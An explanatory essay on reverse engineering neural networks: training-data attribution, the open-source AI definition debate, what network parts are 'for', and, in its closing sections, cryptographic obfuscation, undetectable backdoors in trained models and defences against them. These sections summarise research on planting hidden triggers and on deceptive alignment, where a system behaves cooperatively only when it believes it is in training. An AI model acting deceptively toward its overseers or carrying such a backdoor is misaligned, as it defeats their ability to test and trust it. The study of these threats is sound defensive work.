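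Each of these runs started from an existing base model, so the "source" of the result was a small dataset plus several gigabytes of weights. Most people who adapt a model work this way. In a 2025 debate among developers of Debian, a free operating system, Aigars Mahinovs concluded that for language models the binary is the form people prefer to modify. Russ Allbery (2025) replied that fine-tuning is more like using a library without modifying it. Programmers rarely want to change the standard C library, but Debian still ships its source for when somebody does.

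The comparison is imperfect because calling a library leaves it unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights. Astra stopped Qwen from repeating itself with an edit that needed no training run. But Allbery is right that some changes require more than the weights. To get a model that was never trained on a particular book, a developer has to train one without it, which requires the rest of the data.

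### Tracing a fault to a training example

No table can match weights to training examples the way a debugger matches instructions to lines of source code, because each example may adjust nearly every weight a little, and later examples adjust them again. The nearest substitute is training-data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a particular output. As *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explains, the standard definition of an example's contribution is the change that would result from removing it, and measuring this exactly requires retraining the model once for every example.

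Influence functions estimate the change without retraining:

`I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)`

Here *z* is a training example and *q* is the output to explain. The gradient `∇L(z)` lists how the loss on *z* would respond to a small change in each weight, and `∇L(q)` does the same for *q*. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the average loss over all the training examples curves, and so how much that loss would rise if the weights moved. If the score is high, changing the weights to lower the loss on *z* also lowers the loss on *q*. Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on *q* would rise if *z* were left out of training.

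Suppose a model has one weight and always predicts that number. Trained with squared error on the values 1, 2 and 9, it learns their average, 4. Influence functions estimate that removing the 9 would lower the prediction by 5/3, to 2.33. Retraining without the 9 would actually lower it by 5/2, to 1.5. The estimate divides the difference between 9 and the average by the number of examples, while the true change divides it by one fewer, so with a thousand examples the two would differ by only 0.1 per cent.

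The formula is much harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. *H* also has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks.

Researchers can test attribution scores by retraining models on random parts of the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also describes checking whether examples known to support an answer rank first. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues combined retraining with ranking in *Under the Influence* (2026). For each grammatical pattern or set of facts, they trained one small model with the relevant sentences and one without them. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, and looked at the ten training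 sentences with the highest attribution scores for each question.

The results varied a lot. For the grammar rule that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten came from the filtered sentences. For "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent did, although a standard keyword search reached 100 per cent. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the figure was at most 35 per cent on one collection of text and 26 per cent on Wikipedia.

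Many of the misses made some sense. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, may help a model learn about "himself". For the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the highest-scoring sentences contained only one of the two names in the fact. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because of how the researchers had scaled the scores.

A fact may also have no single place in the data. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that Sindlinger and colleagues thought it had a fair chance to learn. They removed the sentences that contained both names in a fact, and those that contained only one if that name was fairly rare. The retrained model lost 261 facts but gained about 160 others, so its accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. Deleting a line from a C program seldom fixes a different function, but here removing sentences corrected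 other facts, in some cases by removing wrong answers. With Warsaw gone, for example, "Prague" could become the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

These models were small, and attribution may work differently on large ones. The effect of removing an example also depends on the randomness of training, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out, so even retraining for every example might give a different answer with another seed.

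### The dispute over open source AI

Whether training data is source code matters in practice because software licences depend on the term. The *GNU General Public License v3* defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications to it. People who distribute a binary under this licence must also provide the source and scripts needed to generate, install, run and modify it. The definition doesn't require source code to be readable or written by a person, so a dataset could qualify.

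In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI. It defines the preferred form for modifying a machine-learning system as the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to release data they can't legally share, such as medical records, but they must describe it.

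In its answers to questions about the definition, the Open Source Initiative denies that training data is source code. It argues that people wrote the Linux kernel, developers can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild it, whereas even the creators of an AI system find training hard to replicate. The organisation says it asks for training code, although open source programs don't have to come with a compiler, because compilers are standardised and training code isn't. Karpathy expected nearly the opposite in 2017.

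The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, says that the training data is the source code because it is how the model gets programmed. He suggests the label "open weights" for models released without it. Stefano Maffulli, who runs the Open Source Initiative, replied in the comments that its definition does require all the data that one can legally share.

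The disagreement seems to be about two different uses of source code: modifying a program and predicting what it will do. Developers do shape a model mainly by choosing data, as Schneier says, but they can't predict the result by reading the data the way they could by reading the kernel's source. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objects that the definition doesn't ensure the public can reproduce a system. He considers freely licensed public training data the ideal form for modifying a model, but isn't sure it is the only acceptable one. He says turning data into a table of numbers is philosophically much more complicated than compiling, and he expects a good answer to take at least a decade.

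In its slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, the Free Software Foundation takes perhaps the most sensible position. It says that the non-software parts of a machine-learning system have no equivalent of source code, but that training data should be free anyway so that users can retrain from scratch. This argument for free data doesn't depend on whether the data counts as source code.

A proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have barred models released without their original training data or program from the main part of the system. According to the proposal's own appendix, this would have kept out nearly every useful model, and its proposer later withdrew it. Debian's vote in August 2026, reported in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, was about whether contributors may use AI tools.

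A harder case, from another message in the 2025 debate, is that the developers of the backgammon program gnubg might have thrown away their training data, expecting to start afresh if they ever retrained. The weights may then be the best form anybody has for making changes, so they might count as source going by the licence's wording alone. Allbery would still say no, because he thinks source code should let people inspect how software was made, even if its developers didn't keep what that requires. The data would only partly allow that, since it would show which examples the developers chose and how they labelled them, but not what the network learned from them.

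### Compiling a description into weights

Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, built something much closer to a compiler, whose source code is a description in English. A developer might ask for a function that decides whether an email needs immediate attention. The system turns the request into weights in about 2.3 seconds:

1. A language model with 4 billion parameters rewrites the description clearly and adds a few examples.
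2. A second model of the same size, trained for this purpose, reads both versions and produces an adapter, a set of small changes to the weights of a third model.
3. The third model, with 0.6 billion parameters, loads the adapter. It reads the rewritten description and an email, and writes the answer.

The second model doesn't produce every number in the adapter separately. It chooses how to mix 64 ready-made pairs of matrices:

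`A = Σ_n α_n·A_n` and `B = Σ_n β_n·B_n`

`W' = W + B·A`

Here *W* is one of the small model's original weight matrices, which never change. Only the mixing amounts `α_n` and `β_n` depend on the description. The finished adapter takes up 23 megabytes.

On descriptions that were not in the training data, the programs gave exactly the expected answer 73.8 per cent of the time. The small model scored 9.8 per cent when given the description as an ordinary prompt, and a model with 32 billion parameters scored 68.7 per cent. On 1,618 descriptions from real users, the programs scored 51 per cent and the large model scored 52 per cent.

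As source code, such a description is very easy to edit, and rebuilding takes seconds. Spelling mistakes would normally stop a C compiler, but the description still works with them, partly because the first model cleans up the text. With heavy typos, a version that gave the small model the raw description scored 56.6 per cent, while one that used the rewritten description scored 61.1 per cent.

But the description doesn't say which emails are urgent. The second model has to fill that in from what it learned from ten million examples, most of them about other tasks, and the small model adds whatever it learned in its own training. When the program ignores an urgent email, the description may contain no error to correct. The developer can reword it or add an example, but that might not fix the problem. Finding out why the program failed would require studying both models' weights.

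Ordinary code isn't always a good alternative to the compiled weights. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write Python for 100 of their descriptions, and for 33 of them it failed all four test examples. The compiled weights got 64 per cent of the examples for those 33 right. Apart from the description itself, a decompiler for one of these programs might have little to recover that is both accurate and much shorter than the weights.

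*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) describes a follow-up system that trains each adapter further on examples made for its description, and packs the original description into the finished file. Unlike most commercial software, every copy therefore comes with its source, but a user who reads it may still not know what the program will do with a particular email.

### Models whose data is public

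Even when a model's training data is public, researchers may still need to read its weights. Anyone can download the data for Pythia, which the Open Source Initiative lists among the systems that passed when volunteers tested its definition of open source AI. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data. But when Sun and Toneva compared how the two families complete the sentence about Mary and John, they had to examine the activations of both, because nothing in Pythia's data shows which heads copy the name.

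Training data is source code in the sense that licences use, because it is part of what people need to change a system as freely as its makers can. But nobody can learn which program a network runs by reading its training data, even together with the loss, so the data isn't source code in the sense that matters for decompiling.

Having both the data and a readable program is better than having either alone. Lee and colleagues needed the extracted code to see that their counting program had no way to answer 7, and the training data to explain the fault and fix it. Allbery makes a similar point about tampered-with models. Investigators who have the training data can at least look for the examples that did the damage, but otherwise they have to reverse-engineer the weights.

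## What replaces a designer's intent

Someone who reads a binary can usually assume that its author was trying to do something sensible. Yona asks how a programmer would have written a function, and Alex got unstuck on the Jane Street puzzle by asking what somebody would hide in it. Reverse engineers also rely on intent to recognise mistakes. The puzzle's network mishandles long texts, which is a bug only because the designers meant it to compute MD5. Without that intention, its outputs on long texts would just be part of the function it computes.

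Nobody planned the individual parts of a trained network, but researchers still describe some of them by function, calling certain attention heads "name movers" and certain neurons "car detectors". Something other than a designer's plan has to justify these descriptions.

### The design stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "design stance" for predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it works as designed. For example, people can use an alarm clock's setting to predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip.

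Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, considers how people work out a design when they can't ask the designer. The Antikythera mechanism is a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. It was almost certainly a model of the planets' motions, because its wheels turn at the right relative speeds for it to have been a good one. The same reasoning can rule out a purpose. One historian thought that a device called a cerce supported the stones of cathedral vaults during construction. Another concluded that it was only a template, because it would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have.

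Dennett treats the inventor of an object as just another user of it. An inventor may set out to make an alarm clock and produce something that is only good as a paperweight. A robot that adapts to its surroundings may drift so far from its blueprints that its designers can no longer explain it. The blueprints show what the designers hoped for. Dennett also denies that a thing must have one correct purpose.

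If he is right, the lack of a designer matters less than it seems. Alex didn't need to ask Jane Street what the network was for, because MD5 fitted its behaviour so well. This kind of reasoning still requires a candidate purpose. Historians already knew how the planets appear to move, and Alex could look up MD5, but nobody has a list of functions that a neuron halfway through a language model might perform well.

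### A detector nobody wanted

Suppose a network learns to diagnose pneumonia from 20,000 X-rays, half from each of two hospitals. At the first hospital, 40 per cent of patients have pneumonia, compared with 5 per cent at the second. The first hospital prints a small letter in the corner of every image, and the network develops a neuron that detects it.

The neuron is useful in training. A network that predicted the overall rate of 22.5 per cent for every image would have an average loss of 0.77 bits per image, using the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. If it predicted each hospital's own rate instead, its loss would fall to 0.63 bits without any information about the patients' lungs.

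The letter detector is therefore a success by the standard of the training objective. The objective does define what counts as an error, since a confident wrong diagnosis raises the loss. But it scores only the network's final answers, so it doesn't specify what any particular neuron is for. It also doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for a correct answer.

### Functions without a designer

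Biologists have a similar problem, because they talk about what organs are for although nobody designed them. Many philosophers of biology solve it with the selected-effects theory, which defines a trait's function as whatever natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it for doing. Noses help people breathe and also hold up their glasses, but only breathing is a function, because only breathing explains why people have noses. The theory also explains how a trait can malfunction. A broken arm still has a function it can't perform, because that function depends on what arms were selected for in the past.

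*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) extends this to things that don't reproduce, such as synapses, the connections between neurons. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, synapses carrying signals from the open eye drive out synapses carrying signals from the covered one. Garson defines a trait's function as the activity that helped it to reproduce or persist better than others in a population. The members of a population must affect one another's chances of reproducing or persisting. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't their function, because each rock's survival is independent of the others'. Garson similarly denies that Hebb's rule, by which neurons that fire together become more strongly connected, creates new functions by itself.

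Whether gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights in training, counts as selection depends on the definition. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that it counts under a definition that requires random variation, some states that last longer than others, and changes small enough for each state to resemble the last. In training, the random choice of examples varies the weights, poor weights usually change faster than good ones, and the low learning rate keeps the steps small. One objection is that the gradient pushes the weights in a particular direction, so the variation isn't purely random. Arthur replies that breeding counts as selection even though breeders also control variation.

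Arthur's definition doesn't require a population, but Garson's does, so for Garson the parts of a network would have to compete, and they seem to in at least one small network. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the clock-face addition task. The random starting weights contained weak traces of every circle the network could use, but only three to five circles survived training. Circles that were stronger at the start were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85. When the researchers strengthened one circle well above the rest, it nearly always survived. Larger networks kept more circles.

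By Garson's definition, the surviving circles probably have the function of helping the network add. But any of the circles could have done this, and the ones that survived did so partly because of a random head start. So the history is better at explaining why the network has circles than why it has these particular ones.

### Parts left over from training

A part can also outlast its usefulness. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

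`w → w − η·(∂L/∂w + λ·w)`

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. If a weight no longer affects the loss *L*, the first term in the brackets is zero and the weight shrinks toward zero. But with η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, it takes about 23,000 steps to halve. If part of the network became useless 10,000 steps before the end of training, its weights would still be about three quarters of their earlier size.

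In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra warns that such leftovers are easy to mistake for important parts. Some structures may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects of training. She recommends repeating any analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. In her own work, text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that handled new inputs differently. The finished models alone couldn't show whether the worse cluster was just an earlier stage of the better one. Checkpoints showed that some models did move to the better cluster, but others became more firmly stuck where they were.

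The letter detector persists because it lowers the loss, so it isn't a leftover. If gradient descent counts as selection, the detector therefore has a function. It malfunctions if it responds to a scratch that looks like the letter, but not when it contributes to a wrong diagnosis of a healthy patient at the first hospital.

The neuron's history doesn't determine exactly what its function is, though. It may be for detecting the letter or for detecting a high risk of pneumonia, because the two occurred together in training. If a third hospital prints the same letter but has few cases of pneumonia, the neuron works perfectly under the first interpretation and malfunctions under the second.

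Defining functions by history also has the odd consequence that a network's weights don't determine whether its parts have functions. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* discusses a thought experiment about a man who forms by chance in a swamp. Similarly, a random number generator could in principle produce exactly the weights of the X-ray network. A decompiler would recover the same program from both sets of weights, but only the trained network's parts would have functions.

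Garson's theory is meant for biology, not artefacts, and he accepts that biologists sometimes use "function" differently, to mean a part's causal role in what the whole system does. The randomly generated network's parts would have the same causal roles as the trained one's. Activation patching measures causal roles, and this notion of function suits decompiling better. But a causal role doesn't include a standard of success, so it can't by itself show that a part has malfunctioned.

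### What the developers wrote down

Developers do have intentions for how a network should behave, and they sometimes publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic have released long documents describing the behaviour they want from their models. The developers of the X-ray network might have written that it must diagnose patients from their lungs. By that standard, the letter detector would be a defect even when the diagnosis is right.

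So the detector is a function by one standard and a defect by another:

| Standard | What the detector is | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | An improvement | When it raises the average loss |
| Selection in training | A part with a function | When it misses the letter or responds to something else |
| Written specification | A defect | Whenever it influences a diagnosis |

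These answers are compatible. Ordinary software can also do exactly what its programmer planned and still be wrong, if the programmer misunderstood what the customer wanted, though it can depart from the plan too, as the MD5 network did. The letter detector is a flaw in what the network learned. Since a trained network has no plan for its parts to depart from, this flaw is a bug only in the looser sense of something the developers didn't want.

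Of these standards, only the specification expresses what people want, so it is the one to use when deciding what to fix. It doesn't help much in finding the problem, because it describes behaviour rather than neurons, and nobody would think to mention the letter before discovering the detector. The company Goodfire hopes to connect intent more closely to a network's parts through what it calls intentional design, using interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. If this works, developers could prevent a network from learning the letter.

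### Cars and elephants

Perhaps people should design the parts themselves. *Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) compares two ways to get safe transport. People can repair a broken car, or they can tinker with a healthy elephant until it becomes safe and predictable. The car stands for AI systems that people build from parts they understand, and it is broken because these systems don't yet work well enough. The elephant stands for trained networks.

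If simple principles underlie intelligent behaviour, Krueger sees no reason why extracting them from a network should be easier than building a system with them. If there are no such principles, Krueger argues, interpretability won't make capable systems safe. Krueger calls this argument "handwavy" and accepts that interpretability could still be useful as one of several safety measures.

In the comments, John Wentworth objects to the car analogy. He argues that nobody has a broken car that only needs repairs, because nobody knows the mechanics and chemistry needed to build an engine, and that people study the elephant to learn them. Krueger answers that interpretability then becomes much harder, since its tools would also have to reveal these principles. Another commenter, LawrenceC, points out that nobody knows how to build a system from understood parts that does what GPT-3 does. But he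 concedes that researchers had not yet extracted from a large network any algorithm that would have been harder to write directly.

Wentworth's objection is strong for tasks like recognising handwritten digits, where Astra's hand-designed networks did far worse than a trained one. Krueger's argument looks better for Breakout, where Astra could write a good program directly.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on interpretability at Redwood Research, disputes the other half of the dilemma. He argues that researchers can get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger thinks they might need to understand even that. Nanda adds that people may be able to recognise the parts of a network and see how they fit together without being able to invent them. Krueger replies that it isn't clear which is easier, and recommends doing some of both.

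Krueger's *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)* restates the contrast as one between engineering and reverse engineering. One reader replies that a large, well-documented codebase also has bugs and interactions its engineers didn't foresee, so even a designed system may need some reverse engineering. This seems right, and the MD5 network is an example.

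The comparison with an elephant is also less discouraging than it sounds, because biologists have worked out what hearts and eyes do without any blueprint. But a part can have a function in the biologist's sense without being suitable for what people want. Evolution didn't select elephants to be safe for passengers, just as training didn't select the letter detector to help doctors.

### Habits of training instead of habits of programmers

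A reverse engineer can have expectations about what a network contains even though nobody designed it. Yona's educated guesses depend on knowing how programmers usually work. Nanda suggests that patterns in how networks learn could guide guesses in the same way, although he isn't sure that the analogy holds.

Several such patterns exist, including the induction heads found in many language models. According to the Gradient article, language models first behave like simple tables of which words tend to follow which, and learn more complex grammar later. Ding and colleagues predicted with 83.8 per cent accuracy whether a circle would survive, using only its strength and growth in the first few steps of training.

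These expectations are sometimes better than a programmer's. Shaw and colleagues' networks used a lookup table to tell odd counts from even ones, where a programmer would have expected a short loop. Someone who knew that training tends to favour programs with fewer layers would have guessed correctly.

Knowing how a network was trained can therefore help predict what it contains, as knowing a programmer's habits helps predict code, but it doesn't show what was intended. A programmer who usually writes loops correctly also meant this loop to be correct, so an odd result suggests a mistake. Knowing that training often produces shortcuts makes the letter detector less surprising, but no more or less acceptable.

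### What researchers can still establish

Names are also harder to check without a designer. DIRE's variable names could be compared with the ones a programmer had chosen. A researcher who labels a neuron "hospital letter" has no original name to compare it with. The label can still be wrong about what the neuron responds to, but two different labels, such as "hospital letter" and "high risk", may describe the training images equally well.

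Causal claims don't depend on a designer's intent. A researcher can cover the letter on an X-ray, or set the neuron to zero, and measure how much the predicted risk of pneumonia changes. Saphra stresses that causal claims require interventions and that watching a network train isn't enough. She also warns that an intervention can put a network in an unfamiliar state where it behaves erratically. Covering the letter carries little risk of this, because half the training images had no letter. If the predicted risk of pneumonia drops when the letter is covered, the hospital has a good reason to crop its images, whether or not anyone calls the detector a bug.

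## Obfuscation, undetectable backdoors and the limits of reading weights

Covering the letter is enough to expose the hospital-letter detector because nobody tried to hide it. People who distribute software often want to hide how it works. They can obfuscate it by rewriting the program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Malware authors do this to slow down analysts, and companies do it to protect trade secrets. Most of the usual tricks only delay a reverse engineer. Cryptographers have asked whether anyone can make a program that even the most skilled reader could not understand, and their answers apply to neural networks too.

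### What obfuscation can hide

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) describes an obfuscator as a kind of compiler whose output behaves like the original program but is in some sense unintelligible. In the strictest version, called a virtual black box, anything someone can efficiently work out from the obfuscated code could also be worked out by just running the program on inputs of their choice.

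Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The core of their proof uses two programs. Program A contains a long secret password and a long secret reply. It returns the reply if it receives the password, and 0 otherwise. Program B takes another program's code as input, runs that code on A's password, and returns 1 if the result is A's reply.

Someone who can only run these programs will see only zeros, because they have no realistic chance of guessing the password, so they can't tell A from a program that always returns 0. But someone who has A's code can feed it to B, which returns 1. This still works if A is obfuscated, since the obfuscated version still answers the password correctly. So A's code always reveals something that running A doesn't, even after obfuscation.

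These programs are contrived, and the theorem doesn't help anyone read other obfuscated programs. It also doesn't rule out a weaker guarantee, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, and one of them is obfuscated, no test whose running time grows only polynomially with program size can determine which one it was. Clang already does something like this for a summing loop and the matching formula, but an indistinguishability obfuscator would have to do it for every such pair.

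| | Virtual black box | Indistinguishability obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| What it hides | Everything except the behaviour | Which program with this behaviour the author started from |
| What it may reveal | Only the behaviour | Whatever every program of that size with this behaviour reveals |
| Whether it can exist | Not for every program | Yes, under well-studied assumptions |

The weaker guarantee can still protect a secret. Suppose a company's program P contains a trade secret, and some program Q of the same size does the same job without revealing it. Obfuscated Q doesn't reveal the secret either, because anyone who had Q could have obfuscated it themselves. Nobody can tell obfuscated P from obfuscated Q, so obfuscated P doesn't reveal the secret, even if the company never finds Q.

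Neither kind of obfuscation hides behaviour. Anyone who ran an obfuscated `adder2` a few times would guess that it adds two.

For years nobody knew whether indistinguishability obfuscation was possible. According to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator in 2021, assuming that certain well-studied problems are hard.

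### Obfuscating a network

That construction works on Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, prove that if it is possible for circuits, it is possible for neural networks, because each can be converted into the other. A network on a real machine is already discrete, so it amounts to a very large circuit that adds and multiplies. In the other direction, neurons can act as gates. For inputs that are 0 or 1,

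`a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)`

`NOT a = 1 − a`

and these two gates are enough to build any circuit. One can therefore convert a network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back.

Obfuscation would defeat some methods that work on ordinary networks. Sun and Toneva's method, for example, could distinguish compiled sorting programs from counting programs that do the same job. If the networks gave exactly the same answers and had been obfuscated, no efficient method could tell them apart.

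There are two reasons not to worry much about this in practice. First, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes constructions based on this kind of obfuscation as inefficient and far from practical. Second, the resulting network wouldn't look like a trained one. Alex saw at once that nobody had trained the Jane Street network, and an analyst would probably notice that a network consisted of logic gates and know that somebody was hiding something, though not what it was.

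### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

It would be worse if the weights looked perfectly normal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model that contains a hidden mechanism, called a backdoor, and keeps a secret key to it. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

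Goldwasser and colleagues define two ways in which a backdoor can be undetectable. In both, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, but the algorithm has different information:

| | What the examiner has | Where such backdoors are possible | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box undetectable | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
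| White-box undetectable | The full model, including every weight | Two simple kinds of model | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |

One of the simple models computes fixed random features of its input and learns only how to weight them. Its proof assumes that some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. The other model is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. Its proof assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. Both guarantees hold even if the examiner also has the training data.

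The black-box result is a good argument for reading weights. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so the bank could test its model for years without detecting the backdoor. But the result doesn't rule out that an analyst could see the mechanism in the weights. Olah worried about behaviour that nobody thinks to test for, but testing wouldn't reveal this backdoor even if the bank suspected it was there.

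The white-box result gives reason to doubt that reading weights can reveal a backdoor, at least in those two kinds of model. It also makes robustness hard to certify. Suppose a training method guaranteed that small changes to an input never change the classifier's answer. If the method allowed an undetectable backdoor, someone with the key could fool a second classifier on every input, and no efficient algorithm could tell that classifier from the robust one.

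The backdoor may give its owner less power than this suggests, though. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides.

### When honest and backdoored weights are nearly the same

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box guarantee covers only efficient examiners, so unlimited computing time might still reveal the backdoor. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result without that limit. It applies to networks that meet three conditions:

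- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m* and never changes during training.
- In the rest of the network, small changes in the input can't cause very large changes in the output, and large changes in the input can't cause very small ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in an image.

Any efficient method for training such networks has a backdoored version that also gives the trainer a secret. With the secret, the trainer can take any input and produce a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. This could cause a false match in a system that compares images, for example.

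To say how similar the two kinds of weights are, Bogdanov and colleagues use the total variation distance. If honest training produces the weights *w* with probability *P(w)* and backdoored training produces them with probability *Q(w)*, the distance is

`d = ½ · Σ_w |P(w) − Q(w)|`

*d* is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no set of weights can come from both. For these networks, *d* is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. If *d* were 0.1, an examiner given one model, equally likely to be of either kind, could identify its kind correctly at most 55 per cent of the time using any method of analysis, however clever or slow.

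This closeness doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but the trainer's exclusive advantage does. Bogdanov and colleagues show that nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs if lattice problems are hard in the worst case. A fast algorithm for those problems would undermine this guarantee but wouldn't make the weights any easier to tell apart.

The backdoor can leave so little trace because honestly trained networks also contain such pairs of inputs, though nobody knows where they are. A perfect decompiler could recover both networks exactly without showing which trainer had a secret, because the difference lies mostly in what the trainer knows. So this is a limit on detecting bad intentions more than on recovering programs. It is still a serious problem for the bank, which wants to know whether anyone can exploit its model.

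The conditions exclude most networks in use today. Developers of language models normally train every layer, and nothing forces the later layers to keep different inputs apart. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that the conditions are reasonable because random compression is an established way to shrink data while roughly preserving distances. They suspect that the result holds for other kinds of compressing matrix but do not prove it. Their demonstration used a small network that compares pictures of clothing.

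### A game between attacker and defender

A backdoor may be easier to catch in use than in storage. Christiano and colleagues study a defender who sees the model together with one particular input and has to decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. They define this as a game about a class of yes-or-no functions, such as all decision trees of a certain size:

1. The attacker chooses a function from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
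2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random, or the game would be unfair to the defender. For example, with functions that return 1 for a single input and 0 for all others, an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that returns 1 on the trigger and move the 1 to another input. Inserting this backdoor is equivalent to removing one, so the defender would see exactly the same thing whether or not the function had been backdoored.

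With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of answers. For rules of the form "yes if the number is at least *t*", it is 1. No such rule can say yes to 3 and no to 5. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about

`1 − c · VC · ε`

for some constant *c*, and never less than one half. The defender can learn the function afresh from a random sample of its own answers, see what the new copy says about the suspicious input, repeat this several times and take a majority vote. A rare exception is unlikely to appear in the samples, so the copies usually give the original answer.

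The same idea works in practice if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can reconstruct any function in it approximately from examples. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. But for general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. (A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to run backwards.)

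Relearning the function defends against a backdoor without anyone having to read the function, but Christiano and colleagues find this defence unsatisfying. They study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it sees signs that it is still in training. In that case, learning produced the bad behaviour, so relearning the function might reproduce it.

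Decision trees have a better defence, and it does depend on looking inside them. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth *d* receives 1/2^*d* of them. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth *d* in the original tree and one at depth *e* in the backdoored tree. The two trees give different answers on every input that reaches both leaves, and these inputs make up at least 1/2^(*d* + *e*) of the total. So *d* + *e* is at least 60, and one of the leaves must be at depth 30 or more. A random input gets that deep in the original tree less than once in a million times, so if the trigger is chosen at random, the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender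 can therefore flag any input that reaches depth 30, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

This is probably the most encouraging result here for people who want to read networks, since it beats any defence that has to learn the tree first. It may be hard to extend. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula that differs from a very simple one on a single input, but every gate in it looks active and ordinary on random inputs. An equivalent version of the formula has a part that almost never switches on, which would reveal the backdoor. They suggest rewriting formulas before inspecting them, much as a decompiler simplifies code before printing it.

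### How hard it is to search for a circuit

Finding the right part of a network can take too long even when nobody is hiding anything. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses the searches that interpretability researchers run, in multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a separate part.

One such search looks for a small circuit that suffices for a given input, such as a set of at most 20 neurons that, run alone, gives the same output as the whole network. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of exactly 20. Checking one set is quick, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so it has no efficient algorithm unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check has one, which few computer scientists expect. The problem stays hard even if the network is shallow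 or the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest.

Finding a small circuit that agrees with the network on every input is even harder, because even checking a candidate requires showing that the two never disagree. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data often turn out to be wrong on other inputs.

Some easier searches are still useful. A researcher can find neurons that respond to cars and not to other things by running the network on examples. A researcher can also easily find a sufficient circuit that contains at least one neuron it needs. Removing neurons one by one must eventually change the answer, and the circuit just before that change qualifies, though it may contain many unnecessary neurons.

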